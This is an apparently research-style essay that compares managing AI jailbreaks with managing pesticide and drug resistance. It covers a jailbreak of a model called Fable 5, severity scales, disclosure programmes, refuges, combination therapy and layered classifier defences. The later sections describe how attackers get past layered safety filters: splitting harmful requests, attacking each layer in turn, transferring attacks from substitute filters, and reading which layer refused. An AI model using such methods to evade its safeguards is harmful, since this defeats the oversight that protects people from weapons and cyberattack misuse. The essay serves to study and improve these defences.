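Anthropic had expected some bypasses. It considers making any model fully robust to jailbreaks "probably impossible", so it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. Because of this margin, a user can get past the classifiers and still obtain nothing harmful.

In a later post on the safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

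| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, reading system logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

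The margin lies mostly in the third group and extends into the fourth. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets a request past the classifiers but reaches only the margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

A margin gives a developer time to respond only if the developer can tolerate people entering it. If the developer widens the margin after every minor bypass, people will eventually get into the wider one too, and each widening will block more harmless work without stopping anything dangerous.

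### What the patch did

Anthropic nevertheless patched the June bypass. It worked with the government and trained a new safeguard classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had already regained access to Mythos 5.

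Amazon reported the bypass two days after the release, before the new classifier existed, so this patch can't have created it.

The patch did create another problem. Anthropic itself says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is over-refusal, the milder kind of induced failure. Anthropic gives no rate, but even a small one could matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in a million coding requests use the forbidden technique, and that the new classifier blocks 99 of them along with an extra 1% of the harmless ones. It would then block about 10,000 more harmless requests, roughly 100 for each forbidden one.

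Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, and in Anthropic's tests it was one of the models that had found the same flaws. For this technique, the patch may therefore have done little more than move the work to an older model.

The 99% figure also covers only one known technique. Twelve published defences looked similarly strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. Anthropic gives no success rate for an attacker who knows about the new classifier and tries to get round it, so its figure doesn't show how well the repair works beyond that technique.

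Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right about the effect on defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and that attackers can use other models. Even before the patch, security workers had joked about how few tasks Fable 5 would help them with.

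Developers can reverse some of this damage. On 7 August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology that could also be used to make weapons, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). These safeguards are separate from the one it added in June. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has also tried vetting users. By November, when it released the successor models, it had expanded the programme through which security organizations can apply to use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This helps organizations that qualify, but Moussouris had warned in July that most never would.

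### A scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how much the June bypass mattered. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up scores for four things:

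- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for instance, nobody can fix the problem soon.

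Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if no one had fixed it, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would also score zero, because weaker models could do the same work. The company therefore spent two weeks on a jailbreak that would rate as only informational on its own scale, and accepted more false alarms to stop it. The government would presumably have scored the bypass differently.

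If companies measure a jailbreak's severity against other tools, each could score its own jailbreak as minor while the overall danger grows. This could happen when several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, because a jailbreak that unlocks the ability in any one of them adds little to what attackers already have.

CNAS proposes instead to grade a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works on long agent tasks as well as single messages, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. It also proposes that government agencies reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, which would at least take the grading away from the company whose product is at fault.

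### Jailbreaks reported after the patch

In July, FAR.AI's testers failed to break Fable 5 in the comparison of four models described earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that by early August somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got a competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks.

The most troubling later report concerns a repair that may not have worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December, is based on a security researcher's article in *IEEE Spectrum*. The researcher had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that got dangerous information out of Claude, and the company marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he retried one, a technique called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic didn't answer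 his reports.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, confirms that Inception had worked on Claude and on several other companies' chatbots, with almost the same wording. Its record doesn't show that the technique still works on Claude, and the only evidence for that is the researcher's word. If he is right, either the original fix was inadequate or a later change undid it.

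None of these is a variant of the technique that Anthropic patched in June. Inception relies on fictional scenarios, not on requests to repair code. The absence of a public variant is mildly encouraging, but it can't show that the patch stopped attackers from adapting. Attackers who find a variant have little reason to publish it, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with newer versions within months.

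### Which failures reach the developer

A developer can patch only the failures it knows about. Anthropic can find some in its own records, since it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. It relies on outsiders to report many others, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most AI companies make reporting too difficult. Both have a stake in the matter, because Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

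They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

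The agreements can also keep a fix from spreading. A universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who reports it to one company under such an agreement may not be free to tell the others. That company can then patch its model while the jailbreak still works on the others' models.

After the June dispute, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement. They can also report the finding to other affected companies, and publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic still has no equivalent programme for biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that Anthropic was responding to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The June patch fits that explanation, since Anthropic urgently fixed a bypass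 that, by its own account, gave attackers nothing new.

Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and limit how long researchers must stay silent. Eventually, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and alert every affected company at once. CERT/CC has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

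The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were, and how long each took to fix. If it dated each report and noted which earlier technique the jailbreak resembled, researchers could check whether new methods appear faster after a patch, which they can't do with the record of a single patch.

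## Field evidence: refuges, combination therapy and rotation

Farmers and doctors have spent decades testing ways to slow resistance. They can leave part of a population untreated, use several treatments at once, alternate between treatments, or treat less aggressively. Each approach has succeeded in some places and failed in others.

### How a refuge works

Bt crops use a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* to produce a protein that kills certain insects. Farmers have grown them since 1996. The plants produce the protein all season, so selection for resistance is strong. The usual countermeasure is a refuge, an area of non-Bt plants where susceptible insects survive.

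The earlier insecticide example began with one resistant insect in a million and a spray that killed 99% of susceptible insects and no resistant ones. Suppose that 20% of the insects now live in a refuge. The average survival of susceptible insects is then

$$\omega_S = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.208$$

The odds of resistance grow about 4.8-fold (1 / 0.208) per generation instead of 100-fold, so resistance reaches half the population in about nine generations instead of three. That is a modest delay for an insect such as the pink bollworm, a cotton pest that has five generations a year in Arizona.

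The way resistance is inherited can make the gain much larger. The few resistant insects that survive on Bt plants will mostly mate with the many susceptible ones from the refuge, so their offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene. If resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies to survive on Bt plants, the plants kill these offspring too.

Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance, so about one insect in a million has two copies. If mating is random and the plants kill 99% of hybrids, half the insects become resistant after about 15 generations without a refuge. With a 20% refuge, it takes about 270 generations, or more than 50 years for the pink bollworm. The refuge works so well because nearly all the resistance genes are initially in hybrids, which survive no better than ordinary insects.

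The plants therefore need to produce a high dose of toxin. If a third of the hybrids survived on Bt plants, the resistance gene would more than double in frequency each generation while it was rare. When resistance is recessive, the gene's frequency grows by only 0.4% in the first generation. The US Environmental Protection Agency counts a dose as high if it kills at least 99.99% of susceptible insects, because if some susceptible insects survive on a plant, more of the hybrids probably will too.

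### Refuges kept and neglected

*Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2017) reviewed 36 cases, each covering one pest, one Bt toxin and one country. In 16 cases, more than half the insects in some populations had become resistant and the crop worked less well in the field. This took 5.2 years on average. Susceptibility did not decline in 17 cases, and the other three showed early signs of resistance.

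The dose was high in 9 of the 13 cases of lasting susceptibility with available data, but in none of the 17 cases with resistance or early signs of it. This strongly supports the theory, although nobody assigned the doses at random.

Resistance has since become more common. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) counted 26 cases of resistance that had reduced a crop's effectiveness by 2020, up from 3 in 2005. It also counted 30 cases of no decline. Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt*, put the number of resistance cases at 35 or more.

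A large refuge can make up for a dose that is too low. Australian regulators knew that the first Bt cotton did not produce a high dose against the country's main cotton pest, the moth *Helicoverpa armigera*. From 1996 to 2003 they required farmers to plant at least 70% ordinary cotton, and the moth remained susceptible. The United States required as little as 4% for the same toxin, and a closely related pest there, the corn earworm, was resistant by 2002.

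Those are different species, so biology could explain part of the difference. The pink bollworm allows a fairer comparison because it attacks cotton in the three largest cotton-growing countries. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened in each.

| Place | Ordinary cotton | Result |
|---|---|---|
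| Arizona | More than 25% of the area each year from 1996 to 2005 | No resistance, and later eradication |
| Yangtze River Valley, China | About 13% from 2007 to 2009, then more as farmers planted mixed seed | Resistance rose slightly from 2008 to 2010, then fell back |
| India | At least 20% required, but farmers widely failed to comply | Resistance to the first toxin found in 2008, and widespread resistance to two-toxin cotton by 2015 |

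Resistant bollworms in American and Chinese laboratory strains had mutations in the same genes as those in Indian fields, so Fabrick and colleagues attribute the different results to management rather than genetics. The Chinese case is especially useful because resistance fell in the same region after the planting changed, although the refuge alone was not enough to reverse it. Resistant bollworms also did worse than susceptible ones on ordinary cotton and were only partly protected on Bt cotton.

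Chinese farmers created refuges by accident. They bought second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton because it was cheaper and gave higher yields, and about a quarter of the plants lacked the toxin. Elsewhere, a farmer who plants a refuge may lose some of that crop to insects while the neighbours share the benefit. But refuges can pay for themselves. Tabashnik and Carrière cite a gain of $4.3 billion for American farmers who planted ordinary corn. The gain came from cheaper seed and from nearby Bt corn, which reduced the main pest across the region.

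Mixing the seeds also has a drawback, because caterpillars can crawl from one plant to another. A hybrid that feeds partly on ordinary plants may eat too little toxin to kill it. Models and small field experiments suggest that this can speed up resistance, so a separate block of ordinary plants is sometimes better.

Arizona stopped requiring refuges in 2006 and released sterile pink bollworms instead. The sterile moths mated with any survivors from the Bt fields, as refuge moths would have done, but produced no offspring. The programme had released 11.4 billion moths by 2014, according to *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025). Inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls between 2010 and 2018, and the US government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas.

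### Two drugs at once

Doctors usually don't want to leave any of an infection alive, so they need another way to stop resistance. One is combination therapy, which uses several drugs at once so a pathogen must resist all of them to survive.

Suppose that resistance to each of two tuberculosis drugs arises once in $10^8$ cell divisions. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, both arise together once in

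$$10^8 \times 10^8 = 10^{16}$$

divisions. These rates are realistic. *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* gives 4.8 in $10^8$ for isoniazid and 3.2 in $10^9$ for rifampicin, the two most common tuberculosis drugs, which multiply to about 1.5 in $10^{16}$.

A patient with severe tuberculosis may carry $10^{10}$ bacteria. With one mutation per $10^8$ divisions, roughly 100 of them would resist the first drug and another 100 the second, but the chance that even one resisted both would be about one in a million.

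Doctors lose this advantage if they add the drugs one at a time, because bacteria can then acquire resistance to each drug in turn, which is far more likely than acquiring both at once. The first drug kills nearly all the bacteria but leaves the 100 that resist it. If these grow back to $10^{10}$, about 100 of their descendants will also resist the second drug. By the time the doctor adds that drug, the patient has bacteria that can survive both.

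### Results in tuberculosis and HIV

Streptomycin was the first antibiotic to work well against tuberculosis, but resistance soon made it less effective (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017, *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*). In one patient, the share of resistant bacteria rose from one in 88,750 to one in 367 after five weeks of treatment.

Britain's Medical Research Council then tested streptomycin together with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). Streptomycin resistance developed in at most 9% of patients on both drugs, whereas it had developed in 70% of patients after 120 days on streptomycin alone. A later combination of three drugs, including isoniazid, became the first regimen that doctors considered a cure, with relapse rates as low as 4% in some groups treated for one to two years.

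The second drug had to be strong enough to kill the bacteria that resisted the first. A daily dose of 5 grams of PAS was enough to help patients recover, but 41% of them developed streptomycin resistance within five months. At 20 grams, only 7% did. A doctor who watched only the patients' symptoms could have chosen the lower dose and missed the resistance.

HIV is harder to contain because it mutates fast. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* puts its mutation rate at about 3 in 100,000 per site in its genetic code and estimates that the virus infects 100 million cells a day in a typical untreated patient. If resisting each drug takes just one particular mutation, a virus that resists a given drug arises about 3,000 times a day. One that resists two drugs arises from scratch about every 11 days, and one that resists three arises about once in 1,000 years.

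These rough figures fit what happened. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that resistance to the first HIV drugs appeared in nearly all treated patients within six months. Doctors began using three drugs at once in 1995. Each drug can stop the virus from replacing itself, so a virus that resists one should still die out under the other two.

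*Simultaneous or Sequential Therapy for HIV-1* reports a trial from this period that compared starting three drugs together with adding them in stages. After 100 weeks, treatment had suppressed the virus in 78% of patients who began with all three drugs, 45% of those who began with one, and 30% of those who began with two.

*Declining morbidity and mortality* (1998) followed 1,255 Americans with advanced HIV infection. As combination therapy spread, their death rate fell from 29.4 per 100 person-years in 1995 to 8.8 in 1997. The study was not a randomised trial, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

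### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if resistance to one drug doesn't also protect against the other. Suppose a single mutation, arising once in $10^{10}$ divisions, makes bacteria resistant to both drugs, which is called cross-resistance. The tuberculosis patient with $10^{10}$ bacteria then probably already has one such mutant, and the second drug is of little use against it. In a computer model of chronic myeloid leukaemia, *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* found that a third drug added no benefit because one mutation made cancer cells resistant to all three.

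Cross-resistance can also weaken a treatment before anyone has used it. The western corn rootworm, a beetle, became resistant to an early Bt toxin, which also protected it against a newer, closely related toxin. Researchers detected resistance to the newer toxin in the field before farmers had planted any crop that produced it.

Combining toxins that work differently is safer, but resistance to one can still bring resistance to the others. Wang and colleagues bred five strains of corn earworm that resisted Vip3Aa, which binds to different sites in the insect's gut from the older Bt toxins. On average, the strains had no significant resistance to five older toxins. But one strain was 15 times as resistant to them on average as ordinary earworms, so testing a single strain could have been misleading. Combinations may also favour more general defences, as *Evolution of generalist resistance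 to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off* reports in weeds.

Uneven exposure can make a drug combination fail even without cross-resistance. If a patient misses a dose, one drug may stay in the body longer than the others. Some drugs also reach the brain better than others. The virus is then exposed to only one drug for part of the time or in part of the body, and can become resistant to the drugs one by one.

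Feder and colleagues found signs of this in a trial of 327 patients who took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Resistance developed in 79 of them within two years. Of these, 35 had virus resistant to one drug, 36 to two and only 8 to all three. Every virus that resisted just one drug resisted lamivudine.

Lamivudine may have failed first *because* it stays in the body longer or spreads through it better than the other two drugs, which would leave it working alone. In that case, the remedy is to improve the drugs given with it. In the same trial, resistance developed in 79 of 327 patients who received nelfinavir and in 19 of 326 who instead received lopinavir, which lasts longer and spreads better. Feder and colleagues simulated both uneven timing and uneven spread, and neither explained all the patterns they saw in patients.

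Australia and the United States both added toxins to Bt cotton in sequence, with different results. Australia completely replaced one-toxin cotton with two-toxin cotton in 2004, while the pest was still susceptible to both toxins. It switched to three toxins in 2016, and the pest remained susceptible to all three. American farmers began planting two-toxin cotton in 2003, after the earworm had become resistant to the first toxin, and kept planting one-toxin cotton until 2010. The earworm then became resistant to the second toxin, so in many American fields only one of the toxins in three-toxin cotton still works well.

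### Rotation and mixing

Rotation means switching between treatments on a schedule, rather than using one until it fails and then bringing in the next. *Biological lessons for strategic resistance management* describes the latter as the most widely used approach and "rarely effective".

In the simple selection model, though, rotation is no better than using one insecticide until it fails and then switching to another. Suppose a farmer has two insecticides like the one in the example, with one insect in a million resistant to each. If he uses them one after the other, each lasts three generations, or six in total. If he alternates them, resistance to each grows only in the generations when he uses it, so the two still last six generations in total.

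Rotation helps if resistance has a fitness cost, because resistant insects then become rarer whenever the farmer uses the other insecticide. But a small cost can't offset strong selection. If resistant insects leave 20% fewer offspring in the generations treated with the other insecticide, the odds of resistance still grow 80-fold every two generations, and the insecticides last only about a third of a generation longer. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* reports a similar result from a model of Johnsongrass, a fast-spreading weed. In the model, rotating two herbicides slowed the weed's regrowth but did not reduce the risk of resistance compared with using one.

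Pesticide researchers have long argued about whether to rotate two chemicals or spray them together as a mixture. The REX Consortium, a group of resistance researchers, reviewed 16 theoretical papers and found that mixtures did better in 14, rotation did better in one, and one was inconclusive. *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories*, which reports this count, adds that most field researchers still doubt mixtures. This is partly because a mixture increases the pressure on the pest while rotation relaxes it, and partly because the models often leave out how insects move between fields and at what life stage they are exposed to the chemicals.

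Newer modelling has not settled whether rotation or mixtures work better. In one of the genetic models in *The effect of linkage disequilibrium on the evolution of resistance* (July 2026), rotation did better in 74% of simulations and mixtures in 26%. According to the paper, not all of the simulated conditions would be practical in the field.

The two-insecticide example suggests why the answer depends so much on the starting point. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, one insect in a trillion resists both. In most fields no such insect exists, so a mixture kills at least 99% of every kind of insect present. But if one exists and there is no refuge, the mixture multiplies the ratio of doubly resistant to fully susceptible insects by 10,000 each generation. Both insecticides then fail within four generations instead of six.

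In hospitals, "mixing" instead means giving different patients different antibiotics at the same time, with one drug per patient. The alternative is cycling, in which the whole ward switches antibiotics every few weeks or months. Using a mathematical model, Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch argued in 2004 that cycling was unlikely to reduce resistance and that mixing should work better. Bacteria that spread from one patient to the next are more likely to meet a different drug under mixing than under cycling, where they usually meet the same one again.

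A European trial compared cycling with mixing in eight intensive care units. Each unit spent nine months on cycling, in which the preferred antibiotic changed every six weeks, and nine months on mixing, in which it changed with each new patient. The organisers chose the order at random, according to the protocol, *Antibiotic rotation strategies to reduce antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacteria*. The share of patients carrying resistant bacteria was about the same under both. In *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022) later analysed the patients individually and again found no clear difference.

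A smaller Spanish study had a similar result. *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* followed 409 patients during mixing and 560 during cycling in one eight-bed unit. Excluding an unrelated outbreak, 19.3% of patients picked up resistant bacteria during mixing and 15.4% during cycling, a difference that chance could explain.

The trials give hospitals no good reason to expect much from either schedule. They don't refute Bergstrom and colleagues' model, however, because nine months may be too short and patients may arrive already carrying resistant bacteria.

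### The dispute over aggressive treatment

Doctors have traditionally tried to kill an infection quickly and completely, partly because dead germs can't mutate. Read, Day and Huijben challenged this as a general rule in 2011. They argued that if resistant germs are already present, aggressive treatment removes the susceptible germs that compete with them for food and space. Biologists call the resulting growth of the resistant germs competitive release.

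In *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential*, researchers infected mice with both ordinary malaria parasites and parasites that the drug artesunate cleared more slowly. The slow-to-clear parasites reached their highest numbers in the mice given the strongest treatment.

Day and Read (2016) explain in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* how both sides can be right. A higher dose leaves fewer germs to mutate, but it also frees any resistant ones from competition. In their model, resistance usually emerges most easily at an intermediate dose. The best choice is then either the highest dose the patient can safely take or the lowest one that still works, depending on the disease.

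Cancer researchers have applied the idea of competitive release. Some advanced cancers almost always become resistant, so doctors using adaptive therapy try to control them for as long as possible rather than eliminate them. They stop treatment while many susceptible cells are still alive. If resistant cells grow more slowly than susceptible ones without the drug, the susceptible cells hold them back, and the drug will work again later. The surviving susceptible cells act somewhat like a refuge, except that they compete with the resistant cells instead of mating with them.

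*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (2022) reports the results of the best-known trial, which involved men with advanced prostate cancer who were taking abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of male hormones. Doctors tracked the cancer through PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when a patient's PSA fell to less than half its starting level and resumed it when the PSA returned to its starting level.

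| | Adaptive therapy | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

On average, patients on adaptive therapy were off the drug for 46% of their time in the trial. Four of them still had their cancer under control after 53 to 70 months, while the cancer had progressed in everyone on standard treatment.

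These differences are large, but the study was not randomized. The men in the comparison group met the entry requirements but chose standard treatment, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected survival. With only 33 patients, the size of the benefit is also very uncertain. The estimated death rate under adaptive therapy was 41% of the rate under standard treatment, but the data are compatible with anything from 20% to 83%.

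Mistry also criticised the trial's analysis and reporting, and Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) replied in *Response to Mistry*. Earlier trials of intermittent hormone treatment, in which patients took breaks on a fixed schedule, are another reason for caution. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that the breaks made little or no difference to the course of the disease. Adaptive therapy may do better because doctors time the breaks according to each patient's response, but only a larger randomised trial could show that.

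It also isn't clear how many cancers the method would suit. *Adaptive cancer therapy* (2025) raises the possibility that cells that survive treatment through non-genetic changes could be its weak point. According to *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026), the maximum tolerable dose remains the recommended treatment for many advanced cancers and has extended many lives. The paper suggests that it may be a poor choice where resistant cells are already present and a cure is impossible.

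### Conditions for success

The right refuge size depends on the dose and on how rare resistance is. Tabashnik and Carrière suggest that a 20% refuge may delay resistance to a single toxin for a decade or more if the dose is high and resistance is rare. Otherwise, they recommend about 50%. For plants with two independent, highly effective toxins, 10% can be enough. Fitness costs also help delay resistance. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, found that pests were more likely to overcome a Bt crop when resistance reduced their fitness only slightly.

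| Strategy | Conditions that favoured it | What undermined it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge | High dose and recessive resistance, or a very large refuge | Farmers not planting it, or hybrids surviving |
| Combination | Effective drugs started together, with separate routes to resistance | A weak partner, cross-resistance, missed doses, or adding drugs one by one |
| Rotation | In models, a substantial fitness cost | Strong selection with little or no fitness cost |
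| Adaptive therapy | Resistant cells already present, no prospect of a cure, and susceptible cells that outcompete them | Possibly fixed schedules and non-genetic resistance |

Combinations in particular have to start early. *Preventing antimalarial drug resistance with triple artemisinin-based combination therapies* simulated introducing a three-drug malaria treatment in a region where some parasites already resisted all three drugs. If those parasites initially made up less than 1% of the total, they had no major effect. If they made up 4%, their median share after ten years was 35% in one model and 25% in another.

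## Applying resistance management to AI safeguards

Doctors give several tuberculosis drugs at once because if a bacterium resists one, another will probably kill it. AI companies put several safeguards around a chatbot for much the same reason. Bacteria can resist a combination only by chance, but a person attacking a chatbot can sometimes study the safeguards one at a time.

### Layered filters in practice

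Anthropic builds its filters from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules might permit explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A language model writes example requests and answers from these rules, and Anthropic trains two filters, called classifiers, on these examples. One checks the user's request, while the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

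Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. In an automated test, one later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. That version raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

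Further testing showed that attackers could get past separate filters by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by getting an answer that looked harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a single filter that reads the question and answer together. They later added a filter that needs less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first filter is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity.

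| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a stronger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious breach here is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, there was one serious breach, which took testers 30 hours to find. One breach is too little data to prove that the final system is stronger than the first. At the first system's rate, testers would have found three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the cost savings is much clearer.

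Automated attackers have done better than these testers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the filters Anthropic had deployed on three models, and 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests got through. All four researchers work at Anthropic, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Other companies' filters vary widely in accuracy. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, a study published at the ACL language-technology conference in 2026, tested ten attacks against six filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every attack. But PromptGuard, one of the filters that caught the most attacks, also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test. OpenAI's o3, used as a filter, usually let through fewer than 5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts.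 Llama Guard flagged only 6% of harmless prompts but missed nearly half the attacks of one kind on GPT-4o. Most of the attacks were not designed to get past filters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the filters would stop attackers who know a filter is there.

Choosing the right combination of defences can limit how much usefulness a model loses. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that no single defence was always best. Some combinations of defences at different stages made models much safer with little loss of usefulness. This study, too, used existing attacks rather than ones built for each combination.

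### A million tries or three hundred

Suppose that three layers each let through 1% of attempts, independently of one another. An attacker who has to beat them all at once succeeds with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million, so he needs about a million tries on average. If he can instead beat the layers separately and combine the results, he needs about 100 tries for each:

$$\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 p_3} = 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \frac{1}{p_3} = 300$$

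A fourth layer would multiply the million tries by 100 but add only 100 to the 300. The testers of Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, a million tries would take a year of round-the-clock work, and 300 would take less than three hours.

The attacker can beat the layers one at a time only if he can tell which layer stopped him, and if whatever beats one layer still works when he adds the parts that beat the others. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested whether real safeguards meet these conditions. They put one filter before an open model, Qwen3-14B, and one after it. They set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they consider too strict for most products.

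An ordinary attack with 40 tries per request never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests. An attack that dealt with the layers in turn succeeded on 71% of them. Developing it took 507 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, so the layers did make attacking the system harder. The parts of this combined attack also interfered with one another somewhat, so without the filters it worked less well than the ordinary one.

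McKenzie and colleagues then developed an attack on a substitute set of filters and used it against the original set. It succeeded 33% of the time and took only 15 hours of computing. The success rate is slightly inflated because they chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual filters. Still, an attacker may not need much contact with the real system to get past its filters.

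McKenzie and colleagues recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever layer caused it. They also suggest running every layer even after one has blocked the request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one it was. When they tested Claude Opus 4, users could see which component had blocked a request through its programming interface, so an attacker could work out which layers the request had already passed.

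### Layers that fail together

The million-try figure also assumes that the layers fail on different attempts. For two layers that let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attempts, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 1% and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about one in 920. This is the counterpart of cross-resistance between drugs.

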